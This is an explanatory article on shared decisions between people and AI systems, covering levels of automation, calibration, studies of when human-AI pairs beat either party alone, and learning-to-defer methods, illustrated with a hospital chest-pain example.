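# Shared decisions between people and AI: dividing judgement, learning together and keeping oversight

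## What it means for a person and an AI to decide together

A shared decision, or co-decision, is one to which a person and an AI system both contribute judgement, under a deliberate division of roles. Examples include a doctor and a diagnostic program deciding whether a patient stays in hospital, a loan officer and a credit model deciding on a loan, and a programmer and a coding assistant choosing how to repair a fault. Many such pairs face the same kind of question every day for years. An AI system that works with the same people over many decisions, and can keep a record of those decisions, is a standing partner.

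People usually share decisions with an AI in the hope of complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together decide better than either does alone. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) builds complementarity into its definition of hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines together reach goals that neither could reach alone. The definition of a shared decision covers only how people have arranged the work, so a shared decision can turn out worse than one the person or the AI would have made alone.

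Judgement here means a contribution that could have been different given the same facts and that can change the outcome. A program that combines a patient's temperature with forty other values to estimate a 30 percent risk of blood poisoning supplies a judgement, while a thermometer supplies only a fact. The definition includes the words "on purpose" because roles also arise by accident. For example, a hospital buys a program as a second opinion, the night shift runs short of staff, and within months the program in effect determines who sees a doctor first.

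### Tools, automation and outside supervision

A tool that only informs, such as a heart monitor or a plain search of old records, leaves all the judging to the person. The distinction between informing and judging is less clear when the software selects or ranks information. A program that moves six of eighty laboratory values to the top of the screen has already judged which ones matter, and a doctor in a hurry will look at those six.

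Under full automation, the AI's output becomes the outcome and no person judges the case, though people may still do some of the work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes large control systems in which the remaining operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider called these systems semi-automatic and distinguished them from real partnership. A nurse who retypes a program's output because two hospital databases do not connect is in the same position as those operators.

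A person can oversee an AI system without taking part in individual decisions. Oversight is the ability of a responsible person to notice, correct or stop what an AI system does, and shared decisions need it too. A chief physician who reads an AI program's monthly error figures and can switch it off has oversight, but doesn't help decide whether a particular patient goes home tonight.

Two substitutions help to tell these arrangements apart. The first replaces the person with someone who accepts every recommendation, and the second replaces the AI with a screen that shows only the raw data. In a shared decision, each substitution changes some outcomes. If the person who accepts everything gets the same results as the real doctor, the arrangement is automation, even if the job description says otherwise.

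### The stages of one decision

A 67-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a doctor must decide whether to admit her or send her home. That decision involves at least six tasks, and the doctor, an AI program or both can handle each one.

| Stage | With the person | With the AI | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The doctor asks whether she can safely go home tonight | The program finds "chest pain" in the intake note and opens the heart-attack protocol | The program lists a blood clot in the lung as another possibility, and the doctor widens the question |
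| Gathering evidence | The doctor takes her history and examines her | The program collects ten years of records and test results | The program flags that nobody has asked about recent travel, and the doctor asks |
| Weighing it | The doctor judges from experience how worrying the picture is | The program calculates her risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days | Each makes an estimate, and the doctor compares the two |
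| Choosing | The doctor admits her or sends her home | The program admits every patient above a set risk | The program recommends, and the doctor accepts or overrides |
| Carrying out | The doctor writes the orders and a nurse finds a bed | The program books the bed and orders a second blood test | The program drafts the orders, and the doctor corrects and signs them |
| Reviewing | The doctor telephones her a month later | The program logs the outcome and updates its error figures | The doctor goes through the program's list of cases on which the two disagreed |

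Framing is easy to overlook. If the program opens the heart-attack protocol when the patient has a clot in the lung, everyone afterwards will be answering the wrong question, however careful they are. Computers in Licklider's time could only solve problems that someone had already formulated, and one of the two main aims of his partnership was for them to help formulate problems too.

The table also shows why "the doctor has the final say" is a poor description of an arrangement. If the program has framed the question, collected the evidence and weighed it, the doctor has little left to decide. In practice, the columns don't always separate neatly. Licklider expected the person's and the computer's contributions to blend in many operations. For instance, both might draw on relevant precedents, and the computer might then suggest what the person was already inclined to do.

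### Where the idea comes from

In the spring and summer of 1957 Licklider tried to record what he did during his working hours. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into a comparable form. In one case several hours of calculation came before a few seconds of understanding. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it explains the division of labour he proposed three years later. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which together are too common to neglect. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and do the clerical work between decisions. They would also attempt diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a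 clearly secondary status".

The part about diagnosis and pattern-matching has held up least well. In 2020 Akata and colleagues wrote that AI surpassed people in many pattern recognition, reasoning and optimisation tasks. Licklider had conceded that machines might in time outdo the brain at most things, and he proposed his partnership between people and computers for the interim, which he thought might last 10 years or 500.

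People have disagreed ever since about whether the computer in such a pair is a colleague or a tool. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the idea of the computer as a colleague to Licklider, and the idea of it as a tool to the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting human intellect. Tong reads Licklider as proposing a partnership of equals, which goes further than the 1960 paper, where people set the goals and judge the results. Tong places the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman on the tool side, because he wants designers to stop talking about teammates and build "supertools". Tong connects the teammate metaphor with unclear responsibility. Shneiderman also argues that more automation need not mean less human control, since a digital camera automates a great deal and still leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025),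 in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, keep the word "teammate" but reserve the basic goals and the critical decisions for people. The word "partner" in "standing partner" describes a working arrangement and leaves open whether an AI can be a partner in the moral sense.

A more practical line of work began in air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (edited by Fitts, 1951) set out what ten psychologists concluded people and machines each do better. People were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and computing, and doing many things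 at once. The group warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build, and several of the human strengths it listed, including pattern perception and recall, no longer distinguish people from AI. Its answers have lasted less well than its method of comparing people and machines function by function, where others compared them over a whole job.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. Gao and colleagues reproduce it in a later version:

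- At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto and then acts.
- At level 7 it acts and always informs the person afterwards. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

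The book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank created the scale in response to the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended it as guidance for designers. Shared decisions mostly fall between levels 3 and 6. Level 6 is precarious because silence counts as consent, so a distracted person can stop taking part in the decision without anyone noticing.

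Giving a whole decision a single level of automation hides differences between its parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore distinguished four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The chest-pain program might collect records entirely by itself but only suggest what to do with the patient. Adding framing at the start and review at the end gives the six stages of the hospital case. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

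*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment, found that the effects of automation differed greatly between stages. People controlling a changing situation benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as everything worked. When the automation failed, people who had been taken out of that stage found it harder to recover. Automating the choice between options lowered their workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but barely improved results. Generating the options jointly was significantly worse than leaving it to the person or the computer alone. A single laboratory task with 1990s software cannot settle who should do what today, but it is evidence against assuming that sharing every stage is a safe compromise.

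### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

When two parties weigh the same evidence, each needs to know how good the other's answers are and how far to rely on any one of them. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have chest pain, and a later check shows whether each should have been admitted.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The program gives the correct answer for 820 of the patients, or 82 percent. Without the program, the doctor gives the correct answer for 800, or 80 percent.

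Confidence is the probability that a decision-maker assigns to an answer before anyone knows the outcome. The program assigns 90 percent to its answers for 600 of the patients and 70 percent for the other 400.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches results. The program is well calibrated if it is right on 540 of the 600 (90%) and 280 of the 400 (70%), which add up to the 820.

Another program might also be right about 820 patients but give every answer 90 percent confidence. It would be just as accurate, but its confidence would be eight percentage points too high, and the doctor couldn't tell which 400 answers most need a second look. Checking calibration takes a record of many cases because a single case can't reveal this fault. Even a well-calibrated program should be wrong three times in ten when it gives 70 percent confidence.

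### What a standing partner adds

The clearest advantage of a long-term partner over one-off advice is that it can keep such a record. Gao and colleagues describe three stages in how people and AI work together. They first coordinate the timing of tasks, then negotiate over conflicting goals, and finally collaborate, which means sharing authority, deciding jointly over long periods and developing common rules. Each stage needs a longer relationship than the one before.

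Memory lets the program show the doctor the last twenty patients like this one, with what the doctor and the program each recommended and what happened. Memory can also preserve mistakes. If the program learns only from which recommendations the doctor accepted, and not from how the patients fared, it will agree with the doctor more often without giving better medical advice.

Tong describes a loop in which the person's picture of the AI's abilities and the AI's model of the person's goals both change. In co-learning, both sides change in response to each other and to results. Akata and colleagues argue that a hybrid team needs co-learning because tasks, preferences and team members change after the system goes into use. They also see a tension with safety. An adaptive system needs limits on what it may become, and it has to keep track of its own changes, or nobody can reconstruct why it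 gave a certain recommendation on a certain day. A hospital, for example, may be using a program in June that differs from the one it tested in January.

After several hundred good recommendations from a program, a doctor reads the next one faster. This is a sensible way to save time as long as the program stays accurate for the patients the doctor actually sees, but the habit will probably continue after that stops being true.

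Dependence goes further, because the person loses the ability to do without the partner. In 1951, Fitts and the other psychologists raised the concern, without measurements to support it, that a pilot who leans too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control and then need special training for emergencies. Tong, 75 years later, lists the gradual loss of skill among the causes of failure in human-AI teams. A hospital could check for this by having its doctors judge a sample of cases without the program from time to time. If a doctor who used to get 800 in 1,000 right now gets 760, the partnership has reduced the doctor's own skill in a way that the joint results would not reveal.

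### From doing the work to approving it

AI agents have changed what people do in a shared decision. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as files, web browsers and booking systems, with little or no instruction between steps. People who once did the work now often set the task and approve the result.

Suppose the doctor asks an agent to arrange the woman's discharge. It compares her lists of medicines, drops one medicine as a duplicate, picks a date for a follow-up visit, writes to her family doctor and orders a home monitor. The doctor then sees the finished plan and a button to approve it. On the ten-level scale this is level 5, where the computer acts if the person approves. But Sheridan and Verplank's scale concerned one suggestion at a time, and here a single approval covers perhaps thirty small choices, most of which the doctor never saw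 as choices.

Fitts and colleagues were pessimistic about roles of this kind. They wrote that people who watch automatic equipment through long quiet periods become bored and inattentive, and that nobody can take over intelligently in an emergency without having understood the situation for some time beforehand. They wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, and proposed that machines should check people more often than people check machines. The chairman of the committee that commissioned the work expected disagreement on this point, and the group asked for the claim to be tested in real workplaces.

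Approving an agent's work differs somewhat from watching a dial, because the approver has something to read and a definite moment to act. But like someone watching a dial, the approver has not followed the work, which was half of the 1951 objection. Approval contributes judgement only if the doctor has the information to spot a bad choice, the time to look for one and the standing to refuse. A doctor who signs forty discharge packages an hour lacks that time, so the hospital is running full automation with a signature at the end. The hospital could instead have the agent stop for approval before it drops a medicine, and let it book the follow-up visit without asking.

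## Testing whether a decision should be shared

A hospital that wants its doctors to share a decision with an AI program can first test whether a doctor and the program decide better together than either does alone. It needs past cases for which it now knows the right answers. A doctor and the program first judge each case separately. The doctor then sees the program's answer and makes a final decision. The hospital counts how often each of the three judgements was right. It also counts how often the doctor and the program were wrong about the same patient, which matters most because neither can correct a mistake that both make.

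### Who is wrong about which cases

In the chest-pain example, the hospital has replaced its program with a newer version, which gives the correct answer for 850 of the 1,000 patients. The doctor alone still gives the correct answer for 800.

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

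Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right about 950 patients, or 95 percent, and wrong only about the 50 whom both misjudge.

The two accuracy scores aren't enough to calculate that ceiling, because it also depends on how often the doctor and the program are wrong about the same patient. Perfect picking would reach 100 percent if that never happened, but only 85 percent if the doctor also misjudged every patient the program got wrong, in which case the doctor would add nothing. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about roughly 30 patients. The table shows 50, which suggests that some patients are difficult for both.

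Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, built such a table for 3,957 questions that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Three paid raters answered each question, and their most common answer was used as the human answer. People were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have scored 78.0 percent. Errors were less correlated between people and the models (0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), so people complemented the models better than the models complemented each other. The researchers chose tasks on which AI scored below 70 percent, so a workplace with a stronger AI may have less to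 gain.

Shi and colleagues' results also show why the doctor should answer before seeing any advice. When raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. The study compared groups and did not establish that the assistance caused the drop, but a hospital that measures only doctors who already use the program may badly underestimate what they could contribute.

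### When the pair beats both

The doctor and the program disagree about 250 patients. Suppose that whenever they agree, the decision stands, so the pair's score depends on how the doctor handles those disagreements. A selective doctor and a deferential doctor, who would each produce the table above when working alone, might handle them like this:

| | Selective doctor | Deferential doctor |
|---|---|---|
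| Right from the start on both sides | 700 | 700 |
| Program's errors corrected | 60 | 10 |
| Harmful advice accepted | 40 | 90 |
| Good advice accepted | 120 | 135 |
| Good advice refused | 30 | 15 |
| Correct final decisions | 880 (88%) | 845 (84.5%) |

The pair's correct decisions are the 700, plus the errors corrected, plus the good advice accepted. The program's correct answers are the 700, plus all the good advice, whether the doctor accepted it or not. Subtracting one from the other, and doing the same for the doctor alone, gives two conditions:

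- Pair minus program = errors corrected minus good advice refused.
- Pair minus doctor = good advice accepted minus harmful advice accepted.

The selective doctor's pair beats the program by 60 − 30 = 30 patients and the doctor alone by 120 − 40 = 80. The deferential doctor's pair beats the doctor alone by 135 − 90 = 45 patients but does worse than the program by 5. A hospital that compared only its results before and after buying the program would count both arrangements as successes.

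As long as the doctor and the AI keep the answers they agree on, the pair beats the AI alone only if more than half of the doctor's overrides (decisions against the AI's recommendation) are right. The selective doctor overrides the AI 90 times and is right 60 times, while the deferential doctor overrides it 25 times and is right 10 times.

Small trials can mislead. A doctor whose overrides were no better than coin tosses would get at least 60 of 90 right only about once in a thousand trials. In a pilot with 100 patients, the same rates would produce 6 correct overrides out of 9, and coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in four. Even with 1,000 patients, the deferential doctor's 10 out of 25 could easily be bad luck, so the hospital could conclude only that it has no sign of a gain over the program.

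### Eight patterns in seven clinical studies

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of these conditions. They record whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong. That gives eight combinations, which they call reliance patterns.

| Person at first | AI | Final decision | What happened |
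|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | A correct agreement stood |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person abandoned a correct agreement |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person corrected the AI's error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person accepted harmful advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person refused good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person repaired a shared error |
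| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A shared error stood |

"Human Correction" holds when the person corrects the AI's errors more times than they refuse its good advice. "Algorithmic Correction" holds when the person accepts good advice more times than harmful advice. If the pair always keeps answers that the person and the AI agree on, it is more accurate than either alone if and only if both conditions hold. When the AI is more accurate than the person, it is enough to test Human Correction, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

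People sometimes reconsider an answer that the AI shares. The general theorem accounts for this with the number of correct agreements people abandon minus the number of shared errors they repair. The pair outperforms both the person and the AI exactly when the margins of Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction each exceed that difference.

Campagner and colleagues then applied the conditions to seven clinical studies. In each one, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and made a final decision.

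| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Pair | AI errors corrected | Good advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
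| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians and AI together beat either alone in three of the seven studies, those on colitis, colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays. These were also the only studies in which clinicians alone scored higher than the AI. In all seven, clinicians accepted more good advice than harmful advice, so they did better with the AI than alone. The most impressive gain, 9 percentage points on spinal X-rays, came from only seven orthopaedists looking at 12 images. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, and none of them set out to test the theory.

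The four failures are called the "dominance trap", on the theory that a strong AI makes people rely on it so heavily that they stop correcting its errors. The counts point at least partly to a different cause. In the bleeding-risk study, clinicians kept 410 of the 485 correct answers that the AI contradicted, so they were still correcting most of its errors. But they also refused good advice 649 times out of 1,025, compared with 251 out of 1,078 in the colorectal study. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors for people to correct and gives more good advice for them to refuse, so the same habit of overriding it can go from helping to doing harm.

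Good overrides often depend on what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. In the emergency department, the program might rate a woman's chest pain as low risk because her heart tests are normal, while the doctor has noticed her swollen calf and learned that she got off a 14-hour flight this morning. The doctor should override the program. But people also see exceptions where none exist. Human Correction requires them to find more real exceptions than they invent, and the radiologists in the knee study didn't, since 202 of their overrides were right and 238 were wrong.

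### What experiments have found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

They compared results using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and corrects for small samples. This puts experiments that measured accuracy, error or quality on one scale. Compared with the better of the two parties working alone, the pairs scored g = −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of 2.3 points. Compared with people alone, the pairs scored g = 0.64, a clear gain. Like the deferential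 doctor's pair, the average pair did better than the person alone but worse than the better party alone.

Results varied a great deal between experiments. The estimated effect of pairing people with AI was negative when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The positive estimate came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

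Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the pair with 69 percent. For identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI. The person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems they studied, so that skill had a large effect on the result.

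Most of those experiments used AI that was not generative, and AI has improved much since. To test whether the pattern still held, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, including chatbots. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this gap to −0.20. Only 171 of the results included the AI's score on its own, so most researchers could not have noticed if their pairs did worse than the AI. Vaccaro suspects that employers would not notice either, and warned in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) that many organisations may overestimate how well their current systems work.

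The general pattern has therefore held despite a change of technology, and the arithmetic of overrides applies to any AI, however good. But old scores for particular tasks are no longer reliable. The AI may well now do better on a task where people beat it in 2022, which would move that task from the group with gains to the group with losses.

Conversation with an AI may produce better results than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5 percent right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, got 71 percent. People who could discuss a question with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers.

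The same analysis found very different results for 1,621 people in experiments with one-way advice. Wherever the AI was wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. People with advice also achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain that always picking the better answer would have brought. In the chest-pain example, a conversation might lead to the right judgement for some of the 50 patients whom both the doctor and the program misjudge at first. Picking between their two finished answers can never do this.

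Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at working alone. So the hospital can't assume that its best diagnosticians will work best with the program, and should test the doctors who will use it.

### What no combining rule can guarantee

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no simple rule, such as following whichever party is more confident, makes pairs dependable on yes-or-no questions without testing. Even if both parties are perfectly calibrated, any fixed rule that turns their two probabilities into one answer can be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it always follows the same party except when the other is completely certain.

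An invented example with a different doctor and program shows how a sensible rule can fail. The doctor and the program each give 500 patients a 90 percent chance of needing admission and the other 500 a 30 percent chance. Both are calibrated, since 450 patients in each one's higher group and 150 in each one's lower group need admission. If each recommends admission only for its higher group, each is right about 450 + 350 = 800 patients. They agree about 900 patients. For the other 100, one estimate is 90 percent and the other is 30 percent, and none of these patients needs admission.

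Following the more confident party would admit all 100, because 90 percent is further from 50 percent than 30 percent is. Averaging the estimates gives 60 percent, which would also admit them. Under either rule, the pair makes the right decision for only 750 patients, fewer than the doctor or the program alone. Admitting only patients whom both consider likely to need admission would be right for 850, but the hospital could learn this only from a record of both sets of estimates and the outcomes.

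The theorem rules out a guarantee, and averaging or following confidence may still work well in many places. Peng and colleagues describe three ways around it:

- One party makes the decisions, and the other overrides only errors of which it is certain. Being 95 percent sure is not enough for the guarantee.
- The parties make their errors independently, as the jurors do in Condorcet's classic argument for majority voting. Nobody can simply assume this of a doctor and a program that read the same records.
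- Someone collects data on both parties' judgements and the outcomes, and learns from them whom to believe in which cases.

The hospital's test supplies the data for the last of these. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what happens without such data, when a person doesn't know how closely an AI's predictions track the truth. If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, and its predictions track the truth at least slightly, giving them a small weight is certain to improve results on average. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, or the person poor enough, to outweigh the errors they share. Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and language models and found that the two tended to err in the same direction. Telling the model to look for factors that others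 had missed weakened this tendency but didn't reliably remove it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the more of the AI's information a person already has, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two together can outperform either alone. One reason is correlation neglect, in which people treat two opinions as independent although they rest on the same evidence.

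### Whether beating both is the right goal

Some researchers think that complementarity is too narrow a goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, set out four objections:

- It has no firm basis in a theory of how people and AI reach joint decisions.
- People can calculate it only once they know the outcomes, so it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to believe about the patient in the room.
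- It measures only relative accuracy. A pair that is right half the time passes if its members manage 40 and 45 percent alone, and a good average can hide worse results for some groups of patients.
- It ignores how large the gain is and what it costs.

The time the selective doctor spends can change whether the decision should be shared. The pair gets 30 more patients right than the program alone. If the doctor spends four minutes on each of the 1,000 patients, that takes about 67 hours, or more than two hours for each additional correct decision. That might be worthwhile for heart attacks but not for appointment reminders. Using AI also may not save enough time to make up for the time spent checking it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall time difference, but that estimate was very uncertain and used only three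 results.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. The 30 extra correct decisions could be the net result of 40 fewer needless admissions and 10 more patients sent home with a heart attack, which few hospitals would want. The hospital should therefore count missed heart attacks and needless admissions separately.

Ferrario and colleagues accept the objections but keep complementarity as one piece of evidence among several. They argue that a patient or regulator has good reason to accept a joint decision if the process behind it is reliable. A strong sign of reliability is a record of the pair outperforming both the person and the AI working alone. Other signs include validation on new patients, error rates for different groups, proper training and monitoring after updates. Outperforming both isn't essential, because if a program never made a mistake, no pair could do better, yet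 a doctor who always accepted its answer would be perfectly reliable. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to look for "efficient" complementarity, where the gain justifies the effort.

This demotion is sensible and deals well with cost and fairness between groups, but it helps less with the objection about timing. A good record can justify a patient's trust in the process, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor or the program is right when they disagree about her.

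### Leaving it, automating it or sharing it

The hospital should leave the decision to the doctor if the program is seldom right when the doctor is wrong. It should do the same if the doctor accepts harmful advice at least as often as good advice, because the program then takes up time without improving accuracy.

Automation makes more sense if the program is clearly more accurate and the doctor is right where the program is wrong for very few patients, perhaps 10 in 1,000. It is also worth considering if most of the doctor's overrides in a large enough trial are wrong. Mistakes should be easy to reverse, and someone must still be able to notice them and stop the program. When law or ethics requires a person to decide, the shared decision should be compared with the doctor working without the program. Even the deferential doctor's 84.5 percent is an improvement on the unaided doctor's 80.

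Sharing is the best choice if each party is often right where the other is wrong, if more than half of the overrides and more than half of the acceptances are right, and if the gain is worth the work. A hospital may also find that the doctor and the program could correct many of each other's errors but don't. Shi and colleagues, who were in this position, tried 260 ways of choosing automatically between the human and the AI answer, and on average these did 0.3 percentage points worse than the better party alone. The hospital could still try giving some patients, or some stages of the decision, to one party before it gives up on sharing the decision.

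Whatever the hospital chooses, it needs to repeat the test when the program changes. A new version that is more accurate overall can still be wrong about patients the old version judged correctly, and the doctors may have learned to trust the program with those patients.

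## Dividing the cases and the stages

The hospital can let the program decide some cases alone and send the rest to the doctor, or it can give them different stages of the same case. Either arrangement can save much of the doctor's time. But a doctor who never looks at a patient can't correct the program's mistake about that patient, and the program can't correct the doctor's mistake about a patient it never assesses.

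### Learning to defer

Deferral means that the AI passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The simplest rule for deferral uses only the AI's confidence. For example, the AI might send the doctor every patient for whom its confidence is below 80 percent. This rule ignores whether the doctor would do any better. Some patients are hard for everyone, and sending them to the doctor takes time without improving the decision.

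Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that also take account of the person's ability. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) laid its foundations. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, reviewed 63 papers on the subject and set out the general form of such a system:

- A predictor takes the facts of a case, x, and gives an answer.
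- A gating function, g, takes the same facts and chooses who decides. It equals 0 if the machine decides and 1 if the person does.
- A joint loss scores both functions together. It counts the machine's error when the machine decides. When the person decides, it counts the person's error and any cost of asking.

For one case, the joint loss is:

(1 − g(x)) × machine's loss + g(x) × (person's loss + cost of asking)

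Training requires past cases that record the facts, the person's answer and the right answer. The developers adjust the predictor and the gating function to minimise the total loss. The predictor's errors on cases passed to the person don't add to this loss, so training can make it less accurate on those cases in order to make it more accurate on the ones it keeps.

It is hard to minimise a count of errors directly, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the count unchanged but sometimes shifts it abruptly. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A poorly chosen surrogate can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag devised a consistent surrogate, meaning that minimising it leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

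That ideal rule is simple to state. The machine should defer a case when

P(person right on this case) − P(AI right on this case) > c

where c is the cost of the person's time, measured in correct decisions. If the hospital is willing to spend up to 20 readings by a doctor to gain one correct decision, c is 1/20. The doctor must then be more than five percentage points likelier than the program to be right about a patient before the program should defer.

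### The rule applied to 1,000 patients

The 1,000 chest-pain patients might fall into 600 routine cases and 400 others. The totals below are the same as in the earlier test.

| | Routine (600) | Others (400) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 570 (95%) | 280 (70%) | 850 |
| Doctor right | 510 (85%) | 290 (72.5%) | 800 |
| Only the doctor right | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Only the program right | 80 | 70 | 150 |
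| Both wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If the program decides the routine cases and defers the other 400 to the doctor, the result is 570 + 290 = 860 correct decisions, or 86 percent, one percentage point better than the program alone. The doctor reads 400 cases to gain 10 correct decisions, or 40 readings for each. A hospital willing to have its doctor read at most 20 cases per extra correct decision should let the program decide everything. But a hospital whose doctor now reads every case would gain 60 correct decisions and save 600 readings, so the value of the division depends on what it replaces.

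The division gets 90 fewer patients right than perfect picking, which would reach 95 percent. For 70 of them, the program had the right answer but passed the case to a doctor who got it wrong. The other 20 were routine patients whom the doctor would have judged correctly but never saw. Deferring the 400 corrects 80 of the program's errors but adds 70 new ones, because the rule uses only the patient's group, and neither the program nor the doctor is much better than the other among those 400.

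Dividing the 400 patients further can produce more correct decisions. Suppose 100 of them have recently had surgery or taken a long flight, and that the doctor judges 85 of these correctly and the program 60. Of the remaining 300, the doctor judges 205 correctly and the program 220. Deferring only the 100 to the doctor gives 570 + 220 + 85 = 875 correct decisions. This is 25 more than the program would make alone, so the doctor does four readings for each extra correct decision.

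A learned gating function is meant to find such groups, but some patterns in past data can be due to chance. Even the doctor's lead on the 400 is uncertain. The doctor and the AI disagreed about 150 of those patients, and the doctor was right about 80. If each were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the doctor would still be right about at least 80 of the 150 nearly one time in four.

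### Several doctors, limited time and fairness

Early work on learning to defer mostly assumed one person who was always available. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, studied rules that choose among several experts by weighing each one's accuracy against its cost. They proved guarantees both for training the predictor and the rule together and for adding a rule to a finished predictor, which is what a hospital needs if it can't retrain the program it bought.

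Doctors also have limited time. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method called DeCCaF that limits each expert's workload and lets some errors count more than others, so a missed heart attack can count more than a needless admission. If the doctor has time for only 100 readings, the best choice is the 100 patients with the largest expected gain from the doctor's reading. These may not be the patients about whom the program is least confident.

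*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) goes further by making the penalty for asking an expert depend on how busy the experts are. This makes sense for an emergency department, where one more deferral delays everyone already waiting. But a patient whom the doctor would have seen at ten in the morning may get the program's decision at midnight if the doctors are busier then. The hospital should decide openly whether to accept this difference.

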